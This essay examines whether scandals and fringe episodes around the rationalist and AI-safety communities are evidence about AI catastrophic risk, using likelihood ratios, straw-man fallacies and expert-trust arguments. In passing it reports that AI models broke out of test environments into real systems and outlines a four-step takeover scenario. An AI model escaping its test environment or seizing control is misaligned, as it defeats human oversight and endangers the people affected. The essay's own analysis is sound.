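# Whether fringe or absurd episodes count as evidence about mainstream concern over AI catastrophe

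## The question and the movement it concerns

In the autumn of 2026, a dispute that specialists had carried on for about two decades reached a mass audience. Some AI researchers think that advanced AI may kill or permanently disempower much or all of humanity, a possibility called AI catastrophic risk. Critics often answer by pointing to the strangest or worst episodes in the social world the warning came from. They cite Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who failed to help build it; the Zizians, a small splinter group that prosecutors have linked to several killings; and an April 2026 attack on the house of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

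A fringe episode here is an act, belief or event that critics cite against a movement and that most of its members reportedly reject. Critics and members may disagree about whether an episode is fringe. The movement's mainstream is the views and conduct that its leading figures, its institutions and most of its members endorse or tolerate. The dispute is over what an outsider can learn from these episodes about the mainstream and about AI.

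### The resignation and the first reactions

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from huge quantities of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person, and self-improving superintelligence would design its own successors. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

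Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. As The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) pointed out, he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. On his account, researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. In the interview behind Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he added that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he feared that a company under such pressure would later cut corners. He had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

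Colleagues agreed with him in public. About an hour and a half after Coxon's thread, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.) Hubinger put his own estimate above 10% within the next decade and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected similar posts from a member of OpenAI's technical staff and a scientist who had left Google DeepMind in June. These personal estimates sound sincere, but as The Next Web noted, a subjective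 probability for an unprecedented event is not a measurement. Many serious researchers give a far lower figure, and some say it is effectively zero.

Little of this was new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, observed that others had said much the same before Coxon but reached far fewer people. Nolan recalled a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe, and a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had also each disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

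Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action, and others were just as quick to voice suspicion. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, called the affair a "psy op". It also reports that the researcher Parker Thayer traced the thread's early spread to accounts of "AI doomers" who, he argued, drew on the same overlapping funding networks as the AI companies. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups were amplifying the backlash.

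Within ten days critics were writing about the subculture behind the warning. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, wrote that Coxon had moved in effective altruist circles before he worked on a large model. He cited a 2021 fellowship at a London "college of political technology" with reported effective altruist funding, and a scholarship the next year from a foundation central to that movement. Goertzel had learned of the scholarship second-hand, and he conceded that its exact size was "online gossip". If this outline is correct, Coxon already held the belief when he arrived, so his resignation is weaker evidence about what goes on inside the companies than a sceptic's change of mind would have been. The software engineer Ian Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, covered the community's whole history, arguing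 that nobody can weigh the warning without understanding who gives it.

### Rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety

The critics had two overlapping movements in view, and a field of research that both helped to build.

According to the Wikipedia article *Rationalist community*, the first of these movements formed around a group of blogs, chiefly the forum LessWrong and Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten, and first became prominent in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its members try to use reasoning, particularly probability, to avoid mental shortcuts that lead to error. The founding figure is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who has argued since the early 2000s that hostile AI could destroy humanity within decades. His Harry Potter fan fiction brought many young readers to LessWrong. The Bloomberg Businessweek feature *Silicon Valley's Obsession with the AI Apocalypse* calls him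 the community's "intellectual godfather". His best-known line is that the AI does not hate you or love you, but you are made of atoms it can use for something else.

Nobody keeps a membership list, and people disagree about who belongs. In *Book Review*, a 2019 post about the journalist Tom Chivers's book on the rationalists, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes Chivers's description of him as a member. Aaronson writes that for years he knew the leading figures but disliked what he saw as the community's "cultier aspects" and never considered himself a member, though he later drew much closer. Cases like his make it hard to decide whose conduct critics can fairly attribute to the group.

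Effective altruists try to choose their donations and careers by carefully analysing which options do the most good. *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, an otherwise hostile Talking Points Memo piece from September 2026, calls this principle "almost impossible to disagree with". The contested part is longtermism, a name that the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill gave in 2017 to a view already current in the movement. Longtermists argue that the future may hold vastly more people than are alive today and that their interests count, so preventing a catastrophe that would cut that future off may do more good than anything one can do for people now living. They commonly regard advanced AI as the most likely cause of such a catastrophe, which is how a movement about charity became a large funder of AI safety work. Much of the money comes from the Facebook co-founder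 Dustin Moskovitz, also an early investor in Anthropic, through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Outside these circles, many people know effective altruism mainly through Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and donor whom a New York jury convicted of fraud in 2023.

AI safety is a field of work with no creed. Its researchers study how to align AI systems, test them for dangerous abilities and monitor what they do, and its policy staff draft rules for the companies that build them. Rationalists and effective altruists founded or funded many of its organisations, and 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers service, has for years encouraged able young people to take jobs at the leading AI companies and change them from within. But a person can belong to one of these three groups without belonging to the others. A rationalist may give nothing to charity. Many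 effective altruists work on malaria or farm animals and have no interest in LessWrong, and an engineer can spend a career testing language models without joining either movement. Geoffrey Hinton, who told the BBC that week that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate, was working on neural networks decades before LessWrong existed. The field's political allies now include labour unions and a conservative think tank, which, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted in April, do not necessarily share its most extreme fears.

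### One claim and three possible conclusions

The claim at issue is that companies may soon build AI systems that outperform people at most tasks, including AI research, and that nobody has a reliable way to make such systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A system with other goals could kill or permanently disempower a large part of humanity while pursuing them.

Someone who cites a fringe episode against the people who make this claim might be arguing for any of three conclusions. The first is that the claim is false. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, the security writer Nathan Hamiel (2026) rejects Coxon's prediction about the world as "absolutely preposterous", but he also comments on Coxon himself, describing him as "huffing the fumes from the AI psychosis factory".

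A second conclusion is that the people who make the claim have poor judgement. Talking Points Memo argues that rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (ERL), at least in their popular versions, mix absurd ideas with nonsensical ones, and that the presence of so many "AI doomers" in that world is a reason for pause. This conclusion leaves the question about AI open, as the same piece acknowledges: "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine".

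The third is that the institutions these people have built should not shape policy. *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (SE Gyges, 2026), whose title is the author's own accusation, opens with this claim: "These people shouldn't make policy." A reader could accept it and still think the danger is real, and want other people in charge of dealing with it.

Sincerity is also a separate matter, although much of the argument in September was about it. Coxon's unvested shares count against the theory that he was promoting his employer, but they have no bearing on whether he is right, since people give up money for false beliefs too. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Alex Wennerberg (2026) grants that the researchers mean what they say, declines to judge their predictions, and asks why they have such trouble convincing others that they are sincere.

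An invented case shows that strong evidence for one of the three conclusions may be little or no evidence for the others. An association of retired engineers warns a town that the dam above it will fail within ten years, and asks the council to let the association run an evacuation fund. A newspaper then discovers that the association's treasurer stole its subscriptions for six years while the board ignored a bookkeeper's complaints. The council now has a strong reason not to let the association run the fund. But it has learned nothing about the condition of the dam, which the theft doesn't affect, and very little about how well the engineers can assess it. A councillor might reply that a board that ignored its bookkeeper may also have ignored a dissenting engineer. That could be true, but the councillor would need evidence other than the theft to support it.

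### Evidence and the likelihood ratio

Probability theory gives a precise sense to the question of what an episode is evidence for. Take a hypothesis $H$ and an observation $E$. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

A ratio above 1 makes $E$ evidence for the hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 makes it evidence against. At exactly 1 the observation is no evidence either way. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives the amount by which a reasonable person should then change their mind:

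$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The prior odds are the odds one gave the hypothesis before the observation, and the posterior odds are those one should give it afterwards.

Suppose a car will not start, and its owner knows from experience that a flat battery is the cause one time in five. The prior odds of a flat battery are 1 to 4. The owner switches on the headlights and sees that they are dim. Headlights are dim in 90% of cases with a flat battery and in 15% of cases with some other fault, so the likelihood ratio is 90/15, or 6. The posterior odds are 6 to 4, which raises the probability of a flat battery from 20% to 60%. The owner then finds a furious note from a neighbour under the windscreen wiper. The note is more memorable than the dim headlights, but the neighbour was equally likely to write it whether or not the battery was flat, so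 its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 6 to 4.

The same observation can have quite different likelihood ratios for different hypotheses. In the town with the dam, a thieving treasurer is about as probable if the dam is going to fail as if it is sound, so the ratio for that hypothesis is close to 1. The ratio is different for the hypothesis that the association supervises its officers badly. If a six-year theft happens in, say, 5% of badly supervised associations and 0.5% of well supervised ones, the ratio is 10, and a councillor who began at even odds should end at 10 to 1. Asking whether a scandal or a killing is "evidence against the AI doomers" therefore makes little sense without specifying a hypothesis. Nobody has measured the ratios for the episodes around AI safety, and most of the disagreement is over how large they are.

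People hold roughly three positions on how much weight these episodes deserve. Some give them none, because they think an outsider who wants to know whether AI is dangerous should examine the arguments about AI and ignore whom their proponents associate with. Others give them heavy weight, because most outsiders cannot check those arguments, must largely trust the people who make them, and can learn from the episodes how those people and their institutions reason. A middle position gives them limited weight. On this view, the episodes may lower one's trust in particular people or organisations, after allowing for how critics chose the episodes and how often such things happen elsewhere, but they should hardly change one's estimate of the danger itself.

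## The case for ignoring fringe episodes and judging the arguments

Some people would not give any of these episodes weight as evidence about AI risk, because a killing, whoever committed it, does not change how a neural network behaves. They would leave the episodes to the courts and the newspapers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, two of the writers who did most to develop this position, are central figures in the movement that critics attack, so they have an interest in the position being accepted. But they wrote their most relevant essays between 2007 and 2014, before the killings and the attack on Altman's house, and their examples are mostly about religion, aliens and rocks. Philosophers who study bad arguments meanwhile made many of the same points in their work on American politics.

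### Straw men, weak men and hollow men

A straw man is a distorted version of an opponent's argument that a critic refutes instead of the real one. The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey give an example in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014). Philo says that many people want the American Philosophical Association to change its expensive, stressful system of job interviews. Sophia answers that it would be undesirable to abandon the system completely, which nobody had suggested doing.

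*Two Forms of the Straw Man* (Talisse and Aikin, 2006) identified a second form of the fallacy, in which the critic need not distort what an opponent says. *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (Ribeiro, 2008) explains that a critic can misrepresent a whole debate just by choosing a weak opponent. Aikin and Casey call this a weak man. The critic refutes the worst argument the other side actually offers, then suggests a wider conclusion about their case or about them. In one of their examples, a woman defends eating local food on several grounds, including less use of fertiliser, less transport and support for nearby farms. Her critic argues that the fuel savings are tiny and calls the whole movement ludicrous. Even if he is right about the fuel, he has not answered her other reasons.

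The Fallacy Files' *Straw Man* describes a 1992 fund-raising letter in which the evangelical broadcaster James Dobson attacked sexologists for telling children that they could "sleep around with impunity". The US Surgeon General, C. Everett Koop, had been much more careful, telling Congress that only abstinence was completely safe and that condoms were the best protection for people who would not abstain. Even if Dobson described the sexologists accurately, he chose the opponents who were easiest to refute and treated refuting them as refuting everyone who recommended condoms.

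A hollow man is a foolish view that the critic makes up and attributes to nobody in particular. Aikin and Casey quote the columnist Peggy Noonan, who in 2012 wrote a crude speech about abortion and attributed it to "some left-wing men" without naming any.

A critic who claims that safety researchers expect machines to hate us is attacking a straw man, since Yudkowsky famously wrote that the AI does not hate you. If the critic writes that "some doomers" would welcome a world war to stop a chatbot, but can name nobody who thinks so, that is a hollow man. Roko's basilisk may be a weak man, because somebody did post it, but refuting it does not weaken the argument about unintended goals.

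Aikin and Casey think that distorting, selecting or inventing an argument is sometimes acceptable. A music teacher can tell a pupil that her playing sounds like a tortured cat. Two friends discussing the case against gay marriage can start with the blogger who warned that he might next marry his box turtle, to get that argument out of the way. It becomes a fallacy when a critic uses the bad argument to end the discussion too early and to suggest that the other side is not competent to take part. By this test, a reporter can describe the Zizians without committing a fallacy, but a columnist commits one by describing them and concluding that nobody needs to read any AI safety research.

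Stevens (2021), in *Fooling the Victim*, quotes Aikin and Casey's remark that people usually aim straw men at onlookers, not at the opponent. Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, add that listeners can detect the misrepresentation only if they know what the other side really thinks. Many of the 100 million people Coxon's posts reached presumably did not know this, so a weak man would have worked well on them.

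### How common the foolish view is

The internet made weak men much easier to find. In 2006 the blogger Kevin Drum held a contest to name the practice of searching open comment threads for a few crackpots and presenting them as proof that liberals are mad. He announced the winner in Washington Monthly's *Nutpicking*. Drum thought the practice was lazy and also refuted itself, because if anonymous commenters are the best examples a determined searcher can find, the behaviour can't be very widespread. Talking Points Memo's *'Nutpicking' hits the big time* later quoted his view that a critic who relies on such commenters has "made exactly the opposite point".

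That reasoning works for anonymous commenters but only partly for the episodes around AI. Newspapers were already covering the killings, so nobody had to search comment threads to find them, and the coverage doesn't show whether the attitudes behind them are common or rare. The discussion under *Nut Picking*, a blog post about whether the conservative Tea Party movement was racist, reached a sensible remedy: people who argue over such a charge should produce a representative sample.

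The economist Bryan Caplan treated prevalence as the central issue. In a 2015 post on the blog Econlib, he graded eight ways to criticise people for foolish views.

| What the critic does | Caplan's verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. Criticises a named person for a foolish view the person does not hold | Straw man |
| 2. Criticises a named person for a foolish view the person does hold | Fair |
| 3. Criticises a viewpoint for a foolish view that no adherent holds | Straw man |
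| 4. Criticises it for one that some adherents hold | Fair, unless the critic exaggerates how many |
| 5. Criticises it for one that many adherents hold | The same |
| 6. Criticises it for one that most adherents hold | The same |
| 7. Criticises the leading adherents for a foolish view of the rank and file | Straw man if the leaders reject the view, which Caplan thinks fairly rare |
| 8. Criticises the best adherents for a foolish view of the rank and file | Straw man if they reject the view, and much more common |

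By this standard, judging whether a critic is unfair requires comparing how common the critic claims a view is with how common it really is, however silly the view. Caplan, who studies public opinion, expects critics to pass this test often, because foolish views are popular in every camp, including his own libertarian one. He also doubts that leaders are much of a safeguard against such views, since few people become leaders of a movement by correcting its favourite beliefs.

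By Caplan's standard, a critic who attacks a few members of a group and admits that they are few has done nothing wrong. Alexander's *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014) explains why the other members object anyway. People think of a category through its typical examples, and which examples seem typical depends on what they are used to. For most Americans, the typical example of religion is a neighbourhood church. If they hear often enough about the Westboro Baptist Church, which pickets funerals, they may begin to think of that first, even if every report is true and nobody has called it typical. Other believers then have to keep explaining that they don't picket funerals. Alexander also argues that seeing a bad argument for an idea demolished makes people more resistant to good ones, an effect he compares to inoculation.

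Alexander's "superweapon" is a series of such statements, each harmless alone, which together discredit everyone in a group. He imagines a Jew in czarist Russia who hears a true story about a Jewish murderer, then a sermon about the death of Christ, then complaints about bankers. None of it is about him, but when a neighbour refuses to repay a loan, everyone takes the neighbour's side. An AI researcher has a milder version of the same problem if she must begin a briefing to legislators by explaining that she has never met a Zizian.

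Alexander supports this account with examples but no measurements. It also creates a problem for the defenders, because if members have a motive to protest against every damaging story, including the accurate ones, an outsider can't use their protests to tell which stories are unfair. Alexander acknowledges part of this problem. He imagines an atheist whose windows the Westboro church keeps breaking, and grants that this man has every right to complain, although his complaints will also hurt innocent believers. His later "Chinese robbers" argument, that there are plenty of true bad stories about any large group, is about how critics choose their cases.

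### Foolish believers and true beliefs

One of Caplan's readers thought even the sixth item on his list was too lenient. The reader wrote that showing that most adherents of a philosophy believe stupid things does not refute it, because the same is true of all philosophies. Defenders of the no-weight position need this stronger claim because their case would otherwise depend on opinion polls of rationalists.

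The mistake this reader had in mind is close to the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin rather than by the reasons for it. New College of Florida's *Idea's Origin Doesn't Legislate its Validity* gives the example of Einstein, who added a term to the equations of general relativity to make them predict a stationary universe, and later called this his greatest blunder. Cosmologists brought the term back in the late 1990s, after they found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. That evidence, rather than Einstein's genius or his regret, was the reason to include the term.

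A similar mistake is the circumstantial ad hominem, which means dismissing a claim because the speaker's job, income or friends give the speaker a motive for making it. Elon Musk's remark that the Coxon affair was a "psy op" encourages this mistake. If Coxon had taken part in a publicity campaign, people would have good reason to stop treating the resignation as independent testimony, but no reason to think that AI is safe. A speaker's motives stop mattering once the listener moves from relying on the speaker's word to judging reasons that anyone can examine.

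Yudkowsky argues in *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* (2007) that a claim is not false just because foolish or evil people believe it. His examples are a fool who says the sun is shining and Stalin's belief that two and two make four. Even the best idea will attract some bad advocates, so defeating them in argument does not show whether the idea is true.

He gave a more exact version in September 2011, in an essay about flying saucers for the online journal Cato Unbound. Many embarrassing people believe in flying saucers. Their existence would be evidence against aliens only if there were fewer such people in a world with aliens than in a world without them, and there is no reason to expect that. In terms of the likelihood ratio:

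$$\frac{P(\text{foolish believers} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{foolish believers} \mid \text{claim false})} \approx 1$$

A murder by someone who feared AI would be evidence that AI is safe only if such murders were less likely in a world where AI is dangerous, and it is hard to see why they would be. If anything, a real danger would frighten more people, including some unstable ones, so the murder would be slight evidence that AI is dangerous.

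Alexander broadly agreed but thought Yudkowsky had overstated the point. In *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* (2011), he imagines two respected archaeologists, both Mormons. One announces evidence that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, and the other that Zulus descend from Aboriginal Australians. Both claims sound unlikely, but Alexander would pay more attention to the second because Mormon belief supplies a motive only for the first. If he then learned that many Mormons also believed in the Zulu connection on religious grounds, he would lose interest in that claim too. Foolish believers can therefore cancel the value of someone's testimony, but they can't make a claim less probable than it was before anyone testified.

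Discrediting a specialist's endorsement can cancel the support it gave a claim, but it is not evidence that the claim is false. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19. A specialist then endorses it, and the reader assumes that specialists endorse such claims ten times as often when they are true as when they are false. The odds rise to 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%. If the reader later discovers that everyone in this specialist's circle endorses the claim whether or not it is true, the endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1 instead of 10, and the probability goes back to 5%. A critic who wants to use an episode against the warnings about AI would therefore have to show that the people giving them would believe in the danger regardless of the evidence. Even that would only return the reader to the original estimate, and it would not affect the testimony of anyone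 outside the circle.

Defenders can add that people have misjudged AI before because it sounded strange. In *Undiscriminating Skepticism*, written years before ChatGPT, Yudkowsky complained that a minority of educated people put artificial intelligence in the same class as aliens and homeopathy because it sounded like science fiction. Machines that hold conversations and write software are now ordinary products. This is only one case, and a critic could easily list ideas that sounded mad and turned out to be wrong.

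### Screening off

Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* makes the most precise argument for ignoring the source. In his example, Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent who has occasional psychotic episodes, each make a surprising statement about rocks. A listener, Arthur, reasonably gives Barry's statement a 90% chance of being true and Charles's a 10% chance. Then both present equally good technical cases, and Arthur, who knows enough to follow them, looks up the references and finds that they check out. Barry's fame now gives him hardly any advantage. But if Arthur hears one good argument and one bad one, and then learns that the speakers have the same credentials, the good argument is still far ahead.

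Yudkowsky explains the difference with a garden sprinkler. It runs for 10% of the night, and while it is running there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 0.10 × 0.90, or 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should put it at 90%, and gains nothing by learning that it is also night:

$$P(\text{slippery} \mid \text{night}, \text{sprinkler}) = P(\text{slippery} \mid \text{sprinkler})$$

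One fact screens off another if, once the first is known, learning the second adds no information about the question at hand. In this example, night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler, so the state of the sprinkler screens off the time of day.

Yudkowsky thinks that truth, arguments and experts form a similar chain. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and good arguments tend to persuade experts. An expert's belief is evidence for the claim because it indicates that such arguments exist. A reader who already has the full argument no longer needs the indication:

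$$P(\text{claim} \mid \text{argument}, \text{source}) = P(\text{claim} \mid \text{argument})$$

Everything else about the source drops out as well, whether it is a Nobel prize, a strange sex life or a criminal record.

Mathematical proof comes closest to this ideal. Suppose a stranger claims that there is no largest prime number and offers this proof. Multiplying together any finite list of primes and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so some prime is not on the list. A reader who follows the proof learns nothing more about primes on hearing that the stranger is a professor or a murderer. The French mathematician André Bloch killed three members of his family in 1917 and did his best-known work in a psychiatric hospital, but mathematicians still use the theorem named after him.

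A reader can check only part of the argument for a forecast. Suppose someone predicts an AI catastrophe in four steps: companies will build systems that outperform people at AI research, these systems will have goals that nobody intended, their developers will not correct this in time, and the systems will be able to take control. A reader can confirm that the conclusion follows from the four steps and can look up some of the evidence, but the probability of each step is largely a matter of judgement. If the reader gives each step 80%, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. At 60% each, it is about 13%. If the reader chooses between 80% and 60% by asking how good the forecaster's judgement is, the estimate depends on the source as well as the argument.

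Yudkowsky concedes that in practice nobody can eliminate reliance on authority. A good authority is more likely to know about counterevidence, and a listener who hears only the evidence a speaker considered won't discover what the speaker missed. Judging a single step of an argument may also take intuition built on thirty years of experience. But he maintains that this advantage is slight, other things being equal, and that a strong argument easily outweighs it. He writes that "algebra trumps authority", and gives as an example a small error he found in a book by E. T. Jaynes, an authority on probability.

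In the discussion below the essay, one commenter objected that only a few fields have full technical cases written for people who can follow them, and that the arguments people present are often a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that people more often make the opposite mistake and defer to authority when they could partly check for themselves. He made an exception for global warming, where so many different observations bear on the question that a reader who tries to check them all will do even worse than one who tries to decide which authority to trust. The case about future AI also draws on several fields, from computer science to economics, and in this respect it resembles global warming more than a proof about primes.

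### Objections and replies

Critics can answer that the foolish version of a view is sometimes the one most of its adherents hold, and that calling it a weak man then just changes the subject. There is also no official version of the AI safety view. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, say they want to engage with the people who accuse them of endangering the world, but can find "no single text that unifies the AI safety community". A critic told to ignore the fringe and answer the best argument may fairly ask which argument that is. Defenders can reply that he should choose the best one he can find and say which it is, because refuting a worse argument, however popular, doesn't show that a better one is wrong.

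Looking for the strongest version of an argument can go too far. Aikin and Casey describe a fallacy opposite to the straw man, the iron man, in which someone replaces a bad argument with a better one that its author never gave. In a 2012 interview, the Republican congressman Eric Cantor denied that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger defended him by pointing out that tax rates were much lower by 1986 than when Reagan took office. That claim was easier to defend, but Cantor had not made it, and the substitution made the interviewer look ill-informed when she had been right. Someone who answers every criticism of a particular AI forecaster with a better argument that the forecaster never made can likewise make a critic look ill-informed when the criticism is right.

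Attacking the weak version of an argument can also be worthwhile in itself. *Behind every weak argument there's a strong one*, a post on Casey's blog, defends a critic who singles out part of a group, makes clear that it is only a part, and draws no conclusions about anyone else. Many people may hold the bad view, and refuting it helps those who hold a better one. Defenders of the wider group can accept all of this, because they object only to the inference from the few to the rest. The post's final argument, which is less comfortable for them, is that members of the wider group will have to spend time and effort distancing themselves and should have considered that before keeping such company. Alexander answers that people do not get to decide which group others will put them in. The trouble that bad company causes is also a reason to leave a group or police it better, not evidence about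 what an AI system will do.

Most readers, however, cannot check a long argument about future AI, and the critics' best material on this point comes from Alexander. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he reposted in 2019, he imagines someone bringing him a persuasive case that historians are completely wrong about the Early Bronze Age. He would say that it made complete sense and still refuse to change his mind, because he knows that in such a field a false argument would sound just as convincing to him as a true one. The likelihood ratio of a convincing argument is then 1, so its convincingness is not evidence that it is true, and the advice to judge the arguments is useless to him. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, writing 17 years after it appeared, made the related complaint that popular cranks debate better than most experts, that their audiences overrate their own ability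 to follow, and that a partial check can easily miss the one flaw that ruins an argument.

Defenders can reply that a reader who cannot judge the whole argument can often judge parts of it, such as whether a critic has answered a point or only insulted the person who made it. They can also say that an irrelevant fact does not become evidence just because the reader cannot check the argument. This is correct about the danger itself, but the reader must also decide whom to believe, and facts about people's judgement may well be relevant to that. The defenders' best answer is that nobody has to rely on the rationalists, because Geoffrey Hinton and many other machine learning researchers, who have nothing to do with the episodes, also take the danger seriously. This answer is weaker if many of those researchers took their view from the same few writers, because a reader who trusts the researchers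 is then still partly trusting those writers.

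## The case that fringe episodes reveal poor judgement

Critics who give the episodes heavy weight consider outsiders who can't check the arguments about AI catastrophe and must decide whom to believe. If outsiders have to judge the people instead of the arguments, it may matter how those people live, whom they follow and what they have talked themselves into before.

### What a layperson can check

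The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, treated this predicament as a choice between two experts who disagree. The person choosing, whom he calls a novice, has no opinions on the subject or too little confidence in them to use them. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman disagreed, because facts about a speaker can change how far a listener should believe them. In one example, a man rests in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. He has some reason to accept the descriptions, but loses it when he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

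The blindfold removes the reason for believing the descriptions, though it doesn't show that any of them is false. A false nose would have been just as strange but would have left that reason intact. Anyone who cites an odd episode against AI safety researchers has to show that it undermines the reason for believing them, as the blindfold does, and is not merely strange.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use, and he doesn't claim that the list is complete. Odd conduct is not on the list, but it can bear on some of the five.

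| Evidence on Goldman's list | Does odd conduct bear on it? |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments, and how well they answer each other | No |
| Agreement from other experts | Yes, if it shows that people copy a leader's opinions |
| Other experts' ratings, including credentials | Rarely |
| Interests and biases | Yes, if it reveals a motive or a bias that the whole group shares |
| Past track record | Only if the conduct involved a judgement that later events tested |

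A novice can learn something even from a debate she cannot fully follow. If one expert answers every point and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that speed and polish are poor signs of knowledge, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both.

Odd conduct could matter most when a novice counts how many experts agree. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Counting the followers adds nothing to the guru's own word, and Goldman proves this with likelihood ratios. Suppose that two people, X and Y, both believe a hypothesis $H$. The ratio for their joint belief is the product of two factors:

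$$\frac{P(X \text{ believes } H \mid H)}{P(X \text{ believes } H \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H)}{P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ \text{not } H)}$$

The left-hand factor is the strength of the evidence from X's belief alone. If Y copies X whether or not $H$ is true, the right-hand factor is 1 and Y's belief adds no evidence. The same is true if Y follows X only 40% of the time, provided that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong.

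The weight of several researchers' agreement can depend heavily on whether they reached their beliefs independently. Suppose a reader gives an AI catastrophe a 5% chance and thinks a researcher is three times as likely to believe in it if it will happen as if it won't. Learning that one researcher believes in it raises the probability to about 14%. Learning that five reached the belief independently raises it to about 93%. If four of the five copied the fifth, it rises only to about 14%.

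An episode that showed AI researchers taking their opinions from one or two writers would therefore be a good reason to count those researchers as fewer independent sources. A murder or a sex scandal doesn't show that by itself. Novices also have trouble telling copying from learning. Goldman gives some independent weight to the opinion of someone who hears another person's reasons, looks for flaws that person never considered, and ends up agreeing. Physicists mostly learned relativity from other physicists, and it takes some knowledge of physics to see that they didn't just copy their views.

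Goldman illustrates the problem of interests and biases with a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen more promising drugs to test, so bias need not explain the whole gap. Goldman worries more about a bias that an entire field shares, because a novice can't discover it by asking another member of the field. For example, a research community may habitually exaggerate the strength of its evidence to outsiders to win funding.

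He thinks track records may be the best evidence. A layperson in 2000 could not check a prediction that there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone who is there on the day will be able to. People who repeatedly get such things right must know something others don't. Nobody could check a prediction of human extinction after it came true, so a novice has to look at smaller predictions the same people made earlier.

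### Cegłowski's outside argument

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People", is the text of a talk that the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb that October. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarised it again in June. Cegłowski was attacking the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book, also called *Superintelligence*, which argues that a machine with human-level intelligence could quickly turn itself into something far more powerful and very dangerous.

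Cegłowski breaks Bostrom's argument into six premises: thinking minds exist, brains are ordinary matter, minds far better than ours are possible, computers can still become much faster, an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics, and it would want to improve itself. He then gives eleven objections, most of them jokes with a serious point. One is that Stephen Hawking, despite his brilliance, could not have talked his cat into a carrier, so a disembodied machine might not be able to make people do what it wants. Another is that the cleverest person Cegłowski ever met spent his time smoking and playing World of Warcraft, so intelligence need not bring ambition. A third is that the greatest chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make a chip, because making one takes a civilisation rather than a single mind.

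A reader can judge these objections without knowing anything about the people who believe in AI risk. Some of the objections are now out of date. Cegłowski called the subject "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology", but researchers now routinely run experiments on dangerous behaviour in AI systems.

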